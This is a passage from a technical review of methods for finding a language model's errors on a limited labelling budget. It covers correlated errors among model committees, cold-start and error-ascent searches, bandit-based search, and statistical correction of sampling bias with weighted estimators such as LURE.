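If one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, and their errors are independent, both will accept 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% of false claims. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors adds 0.3 × 0.30 × 0.218 = 2.0%, where 0.30 and 0.218 are the standard deviations, for a total of about 2.5%. Disagreement between the models then misses about half of the better model's errors. The overlap can't exceed 5%, the better model's error rate. It reaches that limit at a correlation of 0.69, where disagreement reveals none of the better model's errors.

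Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, on claims from five datasets, giving 498 combinations of model pair and dataset. They took each model's verdict either from its probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether the claim was true, or from a linear probe trained on labelled claims. Average false agreement was 9.1% with one type of probe and 8.8% with the other. With the models' own answers, adjusted to accept as many claims as the probes did, the rates were 13.3% and 14.5%.

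The probes shared fewer errors than the models' answers did because they were more accurate. For one type, the independent part *p*₁*p*₂ was 5.4%, compared with 9.3% for the models' answers, while the part due to correlation was nearly the same (3.7% against 4.0%). Disagreement between two probes exposed only about 40% of the better probe's errors. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so an average is little help in predicting the rate for the pair that a tester plans to use.

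When two models agree on a set of claims, a tester can still rank those claims by how likely the models are to be wrong. Gorbett and colleagues scored each claim by how close the less certain of the two probes was to its threshold, which requires no labels beyond those used to train the probes. The score had an AUROC of 0.71 with one type of probe and 0.77 with the other. The models were wrong on 23% of the top-ranked tenth of agreed claims, compared with 10% of agreed claims chosen at random. A classifier trained to detect false agreement reached 0.82 and 0.73 on the kind of claims it was trained on, but only about 0.65 on new datasets. It also did no better with both models' activations than with those of the better single model, so once two models agree, the second adds little and the useful information is how sure each one is.

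### Whether mixing model families helps

In Gorbett and colleagues' study, choosing committee members from different developers reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe and from 0.42 to 0.35 with the other. But false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% with the first probe, and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with the second. This was partly because two of the five families had a single, relatively inaccurate model, which could appear only in pairs from different developers. Leaving out those families removed the increase, but the one-point fall disappeared among models of similar size.

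The benefit looks small partly because these probes erred around 20% of the time, and errors that frequent often coincide by chance. The correlation between errors matters more when models are more accurate. For two models with error rates of 10% and 5%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce false agreement from 2.9% to 2.2%, nearly a quarter. Mixing families could therefore help more with strong models than the study suggests, provided that it lowers the correlation by as much.

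*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to doubt this. It measured how often two models choose the same option when both are wrong. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions. Pairs of models agreed on 60% of the questions that both got wrong, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

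Having the same developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face data and 2 on HELM. On HELM, agreement on errors was also about 5 points higher when one model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher, after allowing for the developer. The random baseline is too low, since some wrong options are more plausible than others, and a mistake in the answer key would make good models "wrong" in the same way. But both problems are likely to remain when a tester builds a committee from the best models available.

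Newer comparisons show the same pattern. In Ding's audit, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 14 shared errors on 46 GPQA questions. They chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as many as their preferences for particular answer letters would predict. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong option on 6 of their 12 shared errors. About 3 were expected, but with so few cases the difference was not statistically significant.

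Even a different kind of model may make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models that grade text against written criteria with Jev, a classifier-like model that returns only probabilities for the permitted verdicts. The language models repeated 96% of the wrong verdicts about which Jev was most confident, whereas independent errors would have produced 50%. Some of this agreement may come from the human labels, because the models agreed with one another more than with the human raters on most criteria.

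A second model can still be a better guide to the first model's errors than the first model's own uncertainty. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), a second model processes the first model's answer once, without generating any text. Its scores ranked errors better than uncertainty scores from the first model that need a similar amount of computation. Comparing two full answers worked better still, but took 10 to 100 times as much computation. A stronger second model helped on TriviaQA but made no noticeable difference on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Results from the probe on a second model described earlier were similarly mixed, with model size contributing more than model family.

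### A lower bound on shared errors without labels

Calculating false agreement requires labels, which the tester is trying to use sparingly. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove without labels that some shared errors exist. They pair each claim with another so that exactly one of the two is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one, whichever it is. The share of pairs on which this happens is therefore a lower bound on false agreement.

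Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of the 10, both models also accept the true claim. The lower bound is 6%, while the real rate of false agreement is 10%. In the other 4 pairs, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. Those two judgments are consistent with each other, so a check for contradictions cannot distinguish them from correct ones.

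Gorbett and colleagues prove that no better lower bound is possible without labels or further assumptions. The share of false agreement that the bound accounts for depends on the models. When they used the models' raw answers, this share was 71 to 98%, mainly because the models answered "Yes" too often. After correction for this bias, it was 30 to 78%. On three of the datasets, 8 to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, and the bound could prove that at least 2 to 11% were.

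The bound also weakens as models become more consistent. Two models that both accept "Noto plays baseball" and reject "Noto does not play baseball" add nothing to it, even if both are wrong. A low result is therefore no evidence that two models rarely share errors, though a high result is good evidence that they often do, provided the claims in each pair contradict each other. A tester would have to write the opposite claims for a new pool, and a pair in which both claims are true would make two correct models look wrong.

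### Why pairwise correlation is not enough

A third model may catch an error that the first two share. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) covers 67 models from 21 providers. Its main measure is the *all-wrong rate*, the share of questions that every model gets wrong. No method that chooses among the models' answers, including majority voting, can answer these questions correctly. On the mathematics set MATH-500, the all-wrong rate was 5.2% (17 of 330 problems; 95% confidence interval 3.0 to 8.1%). The best single model solved 83.6% of the problems, and choosing a correct answer whenever at least one model gave one would have solved 94.8%.

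Researchers usually report how strongly the errors of two models correlate. Chen shows that with three or more models, these pairwise correlations can't determine how often all the models are wrong on the same question. The following example with four questions and models A, B and C shows why.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong in the first committee | None | B and C | A and C | A and B |
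| Wrong in the second committee | A, B and C | A | B | C |

In both committees, every model is wrong on two questions, and every pair is wrong together on exactly one. Independent errors would produce the same overlap, so all the pairwise correlations are zero. But the all-wrong rate is 0% in the first committee and 25% in the second.

The real models resemble the second committee more than their correlations suggest. Chen fitted a statistical model to the pairwise correlations on MATH-500. It predicted that all 67 models would fail on 2.1% of problems, less than half the actual rate. Using each pair's own correlation raised the prediction only to 2.3%. The gap between the predicted and actual rates grew with the number of models in the committee. Chen attributes it to a few questions that every model gets wrong. If these questions make up a share π of the total and each model fails independently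 on the rest with probability α, the all-wrong rate for *m* models is π + (1 − π)α^*m*. With π = 4% and α = 20%, the rate is 7.8% for two models and 4.03% for five, and adding more models barely lowers it further.

Seventeen problems is a small sample, and a faulty answer key or automatic grader could also make every model fail the same problem. But Chen found a similar result on competitive programming, where 18 models all failed the same 5 of 63 problems.

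Question format has a large effect on how often all models fail. Chen could compare 52 models on 130 multiple-choice GPQA questions, and none of the questions was missed by all 52. When Chen removed the options from 79 GPQA questions and asked for a written answer, all models failed on 10, or 12.7% (95% interval 6.2 to 22.0%), and average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. A panel of five language models graded the written answers, so errors shared by the graders may have affected the result. Guessing explains part of the difference, since if 52 models guessed at random among four options, the chance that all would miss a given question is less than one in a million. A low all-wrong rate on multiple-choice questions may therefore show only that at least one model guessed correctly.

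### Three ways for a committee to fail

A committee can fail in three ways that are easy to confuse. Every member may be wrong, every member may give the same wrong answer, or the most common answer may be wrong. The table compares these failures for five models on a question whose correct answer is C.

| Answers | All wrong | All wrong in the same way | Most common answer wrong | Disagreement flags it |
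|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A, A, A | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A, A, A, B, D | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A, A, A, C, C | No | No | Yes | Yes |

A search based on disagreement misses an error only when all the models give the same wrong answer. Chen's all-wrong rate also includes questions on which the models give different wrong answers, so it is an upper limit on what such a search can miss. Gorbett and colleagues don't need to make this distinction because a true-or-false claim has only one wrong answer. It matters when there are more possible answers. For example, if two models are both wrong on 2.5% of questions and choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, as on HELM, the search misses errors on 1.5% of questions.

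*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. All the models were right on 95 questions, all were wrong on 5, and some were right and some wrong on the other 205. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions and wrong on 48, about ten times as many as the 5 that every model got wrong. The models all chose the same wrong answer on at most those 5 questions.

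When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This average is somewhat inflated if it includes questions that only one model missed, since a single model always agrees with itself. Manrique and colleagues say these correlated errors are why the vote did worse than the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was right on 90.5% of questions. The committee's uneven quality must also have contributed, since its weakest member was right on only 57.7%. Chen found that even three-model votes scored below their best member on average, by 2 to 10 percentage points depending on the test.

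At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues conclude that the group "knows" the answer and voting fails to extract it, but the figure is too weak to support this, because 15 models guessing at random would include at least one right answer on 98.7% of four-option questions. On the benchmark's free-text questions, no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness. Some of the questions that all or nearly all models missed were poor tests of knowledge. A few depended on a document that the models didn't receive, and one had a contradictory answer option.

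### What "flag any disagreement" costs

The simplest way to use a committee to find one model's errors is to check every question on which the members don't all agree. In the Colombian figures, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 276 of the 305 questions and wrong on 29. On 95 of those 276, every model was right, so the rule would not flag them. At least one model disagreed on each of the other 181, so the rule would flag 66% of Gemini's correct answers.

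Checking every question on which any of the 15 models disagree would catch at least 24 of Gemini's 29 errors, because another model answered those 24 questions correctly. Every model got the other 5 wrong, and the rule would flag those too unless all 15 chose the same option. The tester would check 205 to 210 questions and find errors in 12 to 14% of them, compared with 9.5% for random checks. As a score for ranking Gemini's answers, "any disagreement" has an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67.

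So this rule is more useful for identifying questions that are safe to skip than for finding errors. It correctly skips 95 unanimous answers and misses at most 5 errors. But it still requires checking two-thirds of the pool, mostly because weak models disagree with right answers, and one dissent among the 15 models is enough to flag a question.

A smaller and stronger committee would raise fewer false alarms. Claude Opus 4.5, the second-best model, was wrong on 40 questions, so on its own it could have disagreed with at most 40 of Gemini's 276 correct answers, or 14%. It would have missed any of Gemini's errors where both models chose the same wrong option, and their accuracies don't show how often that happened. Another option is to keep the large committee but rank questions by vote entropy, or give more weight to dissent from accurate members, so that one weak model alone can't send a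 question to the expert. Both approaches still need a few random checks of the unanimous answers.

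## Starting without labels and searching outward from known errors

Verified errors can also guide a search. If a model answers a question about one medieval treaty incorrectly, a tester can ask about similar treaties, however confident the model seems. This search can find self-consistent errors, which rank among the safest answers by uncertainty score. But it needs a first error, and the tester starts with none. This is one form of the *cold start*, the stage at which there are too few labels to guide selection.

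### Two kinds of cold start

Most research on the cold start concerns models that have to be trained on the labels being collected. A classifier trained on ten labelled examples has learned almost nothing, so its uncertainty is of little use. Yuan, Lin and Boyd-Graber studied this problem in *Cold-start Active Learning through Self-supervised Language Modeling* (2020) using BERT, a small language model from 2018 that needs labelled examples before it can classify text. On sentences from medical abstracts, divided into five classes of unequal size, selecting examples by entropy gave the lowest accuracy of the six methods they compared, lower even than random selection.

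A classifier trained on only ten examples gives unreliable uncertainty estimates. A large language model under test avoids this problem because it is already trained, so a tester can compute its semantic entropy before anyone has labelled its answers. But without labels showing which answers are correct, the tester can't know which ones are wrong, where in the pool the errors lie, or which uncertainty score suits the model. A tester who trains a small predictor of the model's errors faces both problems, because the predictor's early estimates are as unreliable as the classifier's.

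### Choosing the first batch

The simplest way to start is to label a random first batch. *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning* (2026) still does this for every method that needs a trained model, so that they all start from the same point. Another option is to sort the pool into clusters of similar items and label one from each, which avoids labeling near-duplicates.

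Yuan and colleagues' method, ALPS, combines clustering with a substitute for the missing uncertainty score. BERT was trained to fill in hidden words, so it can already estimate how likely each word is in its context. The surprisal of a word with probability *p* is −ln *p*, which is 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and 6.9 for a probability of 0.001. ALPS computes the surprisal of a random 15% of the tokens in each sentence and sets the rest to zero. It then clusters the sentences by these values and selects the one nearest the centre of each cluster. In the early rounds, ALPS had the highest accuracy on three of four datasets and roughly tied for the best on the medical abstracts. The methods' accuracies converged as labels accumulated.

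ALPS uses no labels, so it can select a thousand sentences at once, which worked as well as selecting a hundred in each of ten rounds. But surprising wording is only a rough sign of missing knowledge. A model may easily answer a question full of rare chemical terms but not know the answer to "What sport does Masahito Noto play?", where only the name is unusual.

A language model can also choose the first batch. Bayer and Reuter (2024), in *ActiveLLM*, showed GPT-4 up to 200 unlabelled texts, asked it to pick 32 for a human to label, and trained BERT on the result. On film reviews, BERT reached 73% accuracy, compared with 56% when trained on random texts. GPT-4's choices beat random ones on all eight tasks in the main comparison, but the margin was less than one percentage point on four of them, and each task used only one random draw of texts. Each of the other models they tried did worse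 than random selection on at least one task. The advantage had mostly disappeared by about 100 labels. Bayer and Reuter also note that later tests of ALPS gave mixed results. Both studies measured how well BERT learned from the chosen texts, not how well a first batch exposes the errors of a current language model.

Newer work uses language models or synthetic data to supply the first labels as well. *LAUD* (2025) has a language model predict the class of every text and builds a balanced starting set from the confident predictions. This would be risky in a search for confident errors, because treating a model's confident answers as correct would train the error predictor to classify as correct the mistakes it should find. *Learning Word-Level Explanations of Text Reuse in Latin Literature with Little Annotation* (2026) avoids this problem by training first on synthetic examples that are correct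 by construction. The equivalent for a knowledge boundary is to write questions from a text that contains the answers.

### What a small first batch can miss

Suppose a model fails on every question in a region that makes up 1% of the pool. The chance that 40 random seeds include at least one question from that region is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%, so about two times out of three the search starts with no sign that the region exists. Raising the chance to 95% takes 299 seeds, nearly all of a 300-label budget. If the model gets half of the region's questions right, 40 seeds reveal an error there only 18% of the time.

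Spreading the seeds over known topics may help little if the failures fill only a small part of a topic. In the Wikipedia search introduced in the first section, Song and colleagues took 40 seed paragraphs from 13 categories, about three from each. If the failing 1% lies in a category that holds a thirteenth of the pool, it fills 13% of that category, and three seeds hit it 34% of the time, hardly more often than random seeds would. If it fills half of a much smaller category, three seeds hit it 88% of the time. Clustering has a similar limit. With 40 clusters, the average cluster holds 2.5% of the pool, so a region of 1% can fall inside a larger cluster whose central question lies outside the region.

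*Enhancing Active Learning Performance with Initial Data Selection Based on Foundation Models* (2026) warns that a first batch can bias later rounds if it over-represents some classes. Song and colleagues ran their search again from random paragraphs without the 13 categories, which showed how their seeds affected the result. For GPT-4o-mini, the first run pointed to history and social science, and the second mainly to baseball and transport projects. The runs agreed more closely for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and o1-mini, whose errors were concentrated in culture and the arts in the first run and in music in the second.

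### Stochastic error ascent

Song and colleagues call their method *stochastic error ascent* (SEA). It repeats the following steps until the budget runs out:

1. The first batch consists of the 40 seed paragraphs.
2. GPT-4o writes multiple-choice questions from each paragraph and rephrases them, giving 25 questions per paragraph. The model under test answers them without seeing the paragraph.
3. A paragraph becomes a *source error* if the model gets more than half of its questions wrong.
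4. For each source error, the search retrieves the 50 most similar paragraphs. It compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. To save computation, it compares article summaries first and then the paragraphs of the closest articles. A random 40 of the retrieved paragraphs form the next batch.
5. The search keeps a record of which source errors led to which later ones. It drops a source error if the average error rate of the paragraphs it led to falls below 50%.

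Suppose the search finds three paragraphs similar to one about a treaty, and the model's error rates on them are 60%, 40% and 20%. The average is 40%, so the search stops looking for paragraphs similar to the treaty paragraph, even though the model failed on it.

These steps don't use the model's uncertainty, so SEA can find an error that the model repeats in every sample. It can check many answers because the paragraph supplies the correct one. Twenty rounds used 20,000 questions for each model. Writing them cost about $30, and the model's answers cost between $0.35 and $48. At the same number of questions per paragraph, an expert with a budget of 300 labels could cover only 12 paragraphs, less than a third of the first batch. To cover more, the expert would have to ask one or two questions per paragraph, and step 3 would then often misjudge the paragraph.

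The search also depends on the quality of its questions, since a faulty question looks the same as a model failure and leads the search to more questions like it. Five students checked 1,000 of the questions and found that every answer was present and correct in its paragraph. This supports the answer key, but a question can have other correct answers that the paragraph does not mention.

Song and colleagues took 1,000 questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly and asked them again with the relevant facts included. GPT-4o got 28.6% right, hardly more than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. They conclude that the model relied on its memory instead of the text. However, in the tests of semantic entropy probes, adding a passage that contained the answer tripled the accuracy of a much weaker model. Unclear questions may therefore be part of the reason GPT-4o seemed not to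 use the facts it was given.

### What SEA's comparisons measure

AutoBencher takes a topic and repeatedly retrieves related pages to build a difficult test. With 2,000 questions per model, models answered an average of 30% of AutoBencher's questions wrong, against 38% of SEA's. For DeepSeek-V3 the difference was twice as large (26% against 42%). However, Song and colleagues gave every model the same AutoBencher questions, while SEA searched separately for each model. SEA's higher error rate may therefore come partly from tailoring the questions to the model, which might also have helped AutoBencher.

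A better test of the search is to remove parts of it, which Song and colleagues did with four models. When they replaced retrieval with random paragraphs, the cumulative error rate barely rose from round to round, whereas it climbed with the full method. Without pruning, the error rate kept up with the full method's for a few rounds and then fell below it, as unproductive source errors accumulated. The question writer was the same throughout, so the improvement must come from where the method searched.

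SEA found "40.7×" as many errors as Automated Capability Discovery, a method in which a language model invents tasks from its own knowledge. This ratio does not show how many times more gaps SEA found, because the two counts use different units. The count for Automated Capability Discovery is the number of failed tasks, while the count for SEA is the number of source errors, each of which is a paragraph with 25 questions. The claim that each error cost 599 times less with SEA has the same problem.

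### A bandit search for confident errors

The method of Lakkaraju and colleagues sorts a classifier's confident answers into groups by their features and confidence scores, then decides which group to sample from next. This decision is a *multi-armed bandit* problem, like that of a gambler who must divide money between the slot machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay more.

Each confirmed error earns a reward of 1, and each label has a cost. In their test on images, the cost was 0.2, so an error was worth 0.8 and a correct answer −0.2. After trying every group once, the method picks the group with the highest value of

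average reward + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

where *t* is the total number of labels and *n* the number from that group. The second term is a bonus for groups that have had few checks.

Suppose 10 checks of group A have found 4 errors and 2 checks of group B have found none. Leaving out the labelling cost, which is the same for both, A scores 0.40 + 0.70 = 1.10 and B scores 0 + 1.58 = 1.58. The next check therefore goes to B, despite its lack of errors so far. After three more correct answers from B, its score is 1.04 and A's is 1.14, so the search returns to A. Lakkaraju and colleagues also give older results less weight as more of a group is checked, because removing the errors already found changes how many are left.

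In one experiment, classifiers trained on pictures of black dogs and of cats that were not black learned to rely on colour and confidently labelled white dogs as cats. The bandit search sampled heavily from a group of white chihuahuas until none were left, and also sampled heavily from a group of brown dogs. It sampled less often from a group of white cats, which the classifiers usually got right.

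Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, object that many such discoveries reveal nothing new. Lakkaraju and colleagues count an answer as confident if its confidence is at least 65%, but a classifier should be wrong on 35% of the answers it gives with 65% confidence. Maurer and Bennette therefore divide the number of errors found by the number expected from the confidence scores, and only a ratio above 1 is evidence of overconfidence. For example, if 100 answers each have a confidence of 0.7, 30 errors are expected, so finding 36 gives a ratio of 1.2.

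Maurer and Bennette tested four searches on four datasets, with 100 labels each. On two of the datasets, overconfidence was greatest just above the 65% threshold, and all the searches did about equally well. On the cat and dog images, the bandit did no better than checking the answers nearest the threshold, and their own search had a median ratio 1.6 times as high as either.

In their search, the reward for finding an error made with confidence *c* is ln(1/(1 − *c*)), which is 1.05 at 65% confidence and 4.6 at 99%. The search also subtracts a penalty that shrinks as the errors found become more widely spread, so finding the same mistake repeatedly adds little. Using this reward on a language model, with self-consistency as the confidence, would need some adjustment because a self-consistent error has *c* = 1, where the reward is infinite.

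### Rewarding a change in entropy

Knowledge Boundary Discovery, the method of Wang and Lu, follows changes in entropy instead of verified errors. GLM-4-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, writes questions for smaller models with 6 to 7 billion. After each response, the question writer receives a reward of

|*E*(previous response) − *E*(current response)|

where *E* is the entropy of the response. It learns which kinds of question earn the most, and sometimes tries a random one. Responses with an entropy of 40 or less count as within the boundary, and those of 170 or more as beyond it. About 20% of the questions fall in between.

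This reward encourages large jumps in entropy, which do not necessarily lead to questions close to the boundary. Moving from a question with an entropy of 26 to one with 211 earns 185, while two borderline questions in a row earn almost nothing. An episode ends when the entropy falls below a threshold, so the question writer cannot collect such rewards indefinitely, but the reward still favours extremes over borderline questions.

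In Wang and Lu's examples, the entropy score probably depends partly on the length of the response. "What challenges might future telemedicine face?" has an entropy of 206 and counts as beyond the boundary, although any of the models could give a sensible answer. "What treaty ended the Russo-Persian War?" has an entropy of 27 and counts as within it, although there were several such wars. The entropy of a single choice among 100,000 possible tokens is at most 11.5 nats, so values around 200 must be sums over many tokens, and open-ended questions invite long responses.

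Wang and Lu compared their method with expert questions and random questions from a popular science book. Over 50 rounds, their method and the expert questions both brought the average entropy below 40, while the random questions did not. This shows that the question writer learned to control entropy. It provides little evidence about errors, because entropy was both the reward and the measure of success.

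*Probing the Knowledge Boundary* searches in the opposite direction and tries to list what a model knows. The most effective of its four strategies was to divide each topic into ever finer subtopics and question the model on each. Searching for what the model knows may be more useful in a pool like the obscure Wikipedia facts of Aijaz and colleagues, where most answers are wrong.

### Searches on newer models

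*Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi et al., 2026) tests assistants that answer questions about meeting transcripts. The transcript contains the answers, so the errors come from misreading rather than missing knowledge, but this search also starts without labels. In each of 20 rounds, one model chooses which kinds of reasoning to test, such as recalling who said something or listing every decision, and another writes ten questions. A bandit score like the one above tracks which kinds produce failures, with half credit for a near miss.

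On five transcripts, the adaptive search found failures in 7.1% of its questions, against 2.9% when the kinds of reasoning were chosen at random. The two did equally well in the first round, but by round 15 the adaptive search had found 3.5 times as many failures. This is expected if the search learns from verified errors, since it has none at the start.

However, the random version is a weak comparison. Writing all 200 questions at once, without feedback, gave a failure rate of 4.5%, and feedback raised that rate by a factor of about 1.6. GPT-5.2 judged the answers. When Khairy and colleagues tested this judge on prepared answers, 85% of the failures it reported were real. Its reports could be less reliable in an actual search, where failures are much rarer.

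Khairy and colleagues also found a possible source of seeds in the questions that weaker GPT models had failed. A stronger GPT model failed on these questions 17 to 20% of the time, compared with a failure rate of 5.2% in a complete new search on GPT-5.2-chat. A tester could therefore start from the known errors of an older model, although this would not help find errors that only the new model makes.

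*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from questions in existing benchmarks. Its search alternates between writing questions on new topics and writing variants of earlier questions, favouring questions whose follow-ups have often led to failures. The question writer can use web search and run code to establish the right answer. Error rates across five benchmarks were 35 to 47% for Grok-4.1-fast and 36 to 46% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Llama-3.1-8B's error rates were 71 to 90% with ProbeLLM and 38 to 67% with AutoDetect, an earlier method.

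The table sets out what each search tries to find and where the verdicts come from.

| Search | What it rewards | Source of the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| SEA | Paragraphs with an error rate above 50% | Answers taken from Wikipedia |
| Lakkaraju and colleagues | Each confident error, minus the cost of the label | Trusted label |
| Maurer and Bennette | Errors made with high confidence and spread widely | Trusted label |
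| Knowledge Boundary Discovery | A large change in response entropy | None |
| Evaluation-as-Search | Failures, with half credit for near misses | GPT-5.2 and the transcript |
| ProbeLLM | Questions whose follow-ups often fail | GPT-5.2 and a verified answer |

### Do errors cluster?

Searching outward from known errors works only if errors tend to occur near other errors. Lakkaraju and colleagues explicitly assume that confident errors are concentrated in certain parts of the data, and that the available features can distinguish those parts. They write that if the features can't do so, no algorithm will do better than a blind search.

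Their own experiments cannot show how often this holds, because they created most of the errors by removing whole groups, such as white dogs, from the training data, and errors made this way are bound to cluster. SEA provides better evidence, since nobody planted errors in GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3, and paragraphs similar to known failures still produced more errors than random ones. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) reports something similar for safety tests. It used prompt features to rank prompts that had not yet produced a failure, then drew extra samples for the highest-ranked, which uncovered more hidden failures for a given budget.

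But the clustering appears to be loose. Song and colleagues trained two versions of BERT to predict from a paragraph's text whether GPT-4o would get most of the questions about it wrong. On 4,402 paragraphs from 50 rounds of search, the predictions were right only 66 to 68% of the time. The task was harder than it would be for a whole pool, because the search had already selected paragraphs that resembled failures. Even so, the model can know the facts in one paragraph but not those in another with similar content.

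ProbeLLM uses an algorithm to group the failures it finds and treats outliers as noise. The noise rate, presumably the share of failures that fit into no group, ranged from 32% for Grok-4.1-fast to 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The share of isolated failures in an ordinary pool of questions could be higher, because ProbeLLM writes variants of earlier questions, which should make its failures more alike. It could also be lower, because the algorithm may count failures on the edge of a real group as noise.

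Whether an error counts as isolated depends on how the search measures similarity. If the model says that Noto plays baseball because it associates Japanese names with that sport, it may make the same mistake about other Japanese footballers. A search that compares names and nationalities might find those errors. One that compares topics might retrieve articles about famous European footballers, find no errors, and treat the first error as isolated.

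In the pool of 10,000 questions from the first section, errors cluster among the 1,000 treaty questions. The model gets 60% of these wrong, compared with 5% of the other 9,000. A random first batch of 40 contains about four errors on average, two or three of them about treaties, and has an 8% chance of containing no treaty error. Searching near a treaty error leads to questions that the model gets wrong 60% of the time. If the other errors are scattered evenly, searching near one of them leads to questions with an error rate of only 5%, compared with 10.5% for random selection. A tester can check whether an error belongs to a cluster by labelling a few of its nearest neighbours, and SEA's pruning does this automatically.

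Suppose the model gives the wrong year for one treaty on a subject it otherwise knows well. It gives the same year in every sample, so its uncertainty is low. Other models have learned the same wrong year, so a committee of models agrees on it. The model answers all the neighbouring questions correctly, so a search outward from verified errors won't reach this one. Only a check made for some other reason will find it. Labelling 300 random questions from a pool of 10,000 has a 3% chance of including it.

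Random checks can at least help estimate an upper limit for the number of such errors. If 100 random checks of answers that every method classifies as safe turn up no error, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of those answers are wrong. In a group of 10,000 such answers, almost 300 could still be wrong.

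## Sampling bias in the questions selected

As in the treaty example, a search for errors exaggerates how often a model is wrong overall. Statisticians call the difference between the selected questions and the population they came from *sampling bias*. Suppose a model gets 100 questions wrong in a pool of 1,000. An uncertainty score divides the pool into an uncertain group of 200 questions, with 80 of the errors, and a confident group of 800, with the other 20. A tester who can label 100 questions picks 80 at random from the uncertain group and 20 at random from the confident one.

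The model is wrong on 40% of the uncertain questions, so the 80 labels there should reveal 32 errors. It is wrong on 2.5% of the confident questions, so the 20 labels there should reveal half an error. The expected raw error rate is 32.5%, more than three times the true rate of 10%. For the same reason, the 38% error rate in Song and colleagues' search applies to the paragraphs it visited, not to Wikipedia as a whole.

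To correct the figure, the tester can weight each group's error rate by its share of the pool:

0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 8% + 2% = 10%

*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* proves that this estimate is right on average for any way of grouping the pool and dividing the labels, as long as every group gets at least one label and selection within each group is random.

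The weighted estimate is right on average over many repetitions of the search, but the tester runs it only once. There is a 60% chance that the 20 confident labels contain no error, in which case the weighted estimate is about 8%. There is a 31% chance that they contain exactly one, in which case the estimate is about 12%, because one error in 20 labels stands for 40 errors in the group of 800. Either way, 19 or 20 confident errors remain in the pool, and weighting does not identify them.

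The best way to divide the 100 labels also depends on the goal. The table compares three options, and its last column gives the standard deviation of the estimated error rate. The estimates in the first two rows are weighted.

| Uncertain / confident labels | Errors found | Confident errors among them | Typical error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 / 20 | 32.5 | 0.5 | 2.9 points |
| 44 / 56 | 19 | 1.4 | 2.1 points |
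| Random, about 20 / 80 | 10 | 2 | 2.8 points |

The first division finds the most errors but measures the error rate no better than random selection, because it leaves only 20 labels to represent the 800 confident questions. The second is the most precise and follows a rule named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, which gives each group labels in proportion to its size times √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the group's error rate. This works out to 200 × 0.49 = 98 for the uncertain group and 800 × 0.156 = 125 for the confident one, so the labels are split 44 to 56.

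### A weight for every label

Groups are easy to weight because all their members have the same chance of selection. Many acquisition functions instead give each question its own score and update the scores after every label. For this case, Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, derive the *levelled unbiased risk estimator*, or LURE:

estimate = (1/*M*) Σ *v*ₘ*L*ₘ

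*v*ₘ = 1 + (*N* − *M*)/(*N* − *m*) × [1/((*N* − *m* + 1)*q*ₘ) − 1]

- *N* is the number of questions in the pool, and *M* is the number of labels.
- *m* is a label's place in the order of selection, from 1 to *M*.
- *L*ₘ is the loss on that question, here 1 if the model is wrong and 0 if it is right.
- *q*ₘ is the probability with which the procedure picked that question from those still unlabelled.
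- *v*ₘ is the weight of the label.

At step *m* there are *N* − *m* + 1 unlabelled questions, so random selection would pick each with probability 1/(*N* − *m* + 1). Dividing this by *q*ₘ gives how many times more likely the question was to be picked under random selection than under the procedure. Suppose the tester draws from the 200 uncertain questions 80% of the time and from the 800 confident ones 20% of the time. On the first draw, each uncertain question has a probability of 0.8/200 = 0.004, four times the 0.001 of random selection, and gets a weight of 0.32. Each confident question has a probability of 0.2/800 = 0.00025 and gets a weight of 3.7.

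The factor (*N* − *M*)/(*N* − *m*) makes the average weight 1 at every step. A simpler version of the estimator without this factor gives early labels more weight than late ones, even under random selection. If selection is random, or if the tester labels the whole pool, every weight is exactly 1 and LURE is the ordinary average.

LURE is unbiased only if every unlabelled question has a positive chance of selection at every step. Always taking the top-scoring question breaks this condition, because that question has a probability of 1 and all the others have 0. In the example, the first 100 picks would all come from the uncertain group. Using *q* = 1 in the formula anyway would give weights that fall from 0.10 to 0.001 and, if the errors are spread evenly through the picks, an estimate of about 2%. At each step, the formula would count only the errors found so far and treat the rest of the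 pool as correct.

A procedure that draws at random from the uncertain group but never from the confident one is also biased, though less so. Farquhar and colleagues show that its estimate is too low by the total loss on the ignored questions divided by *N*. Here the shortfall is 20/1,000, so the estimate would average 8%.

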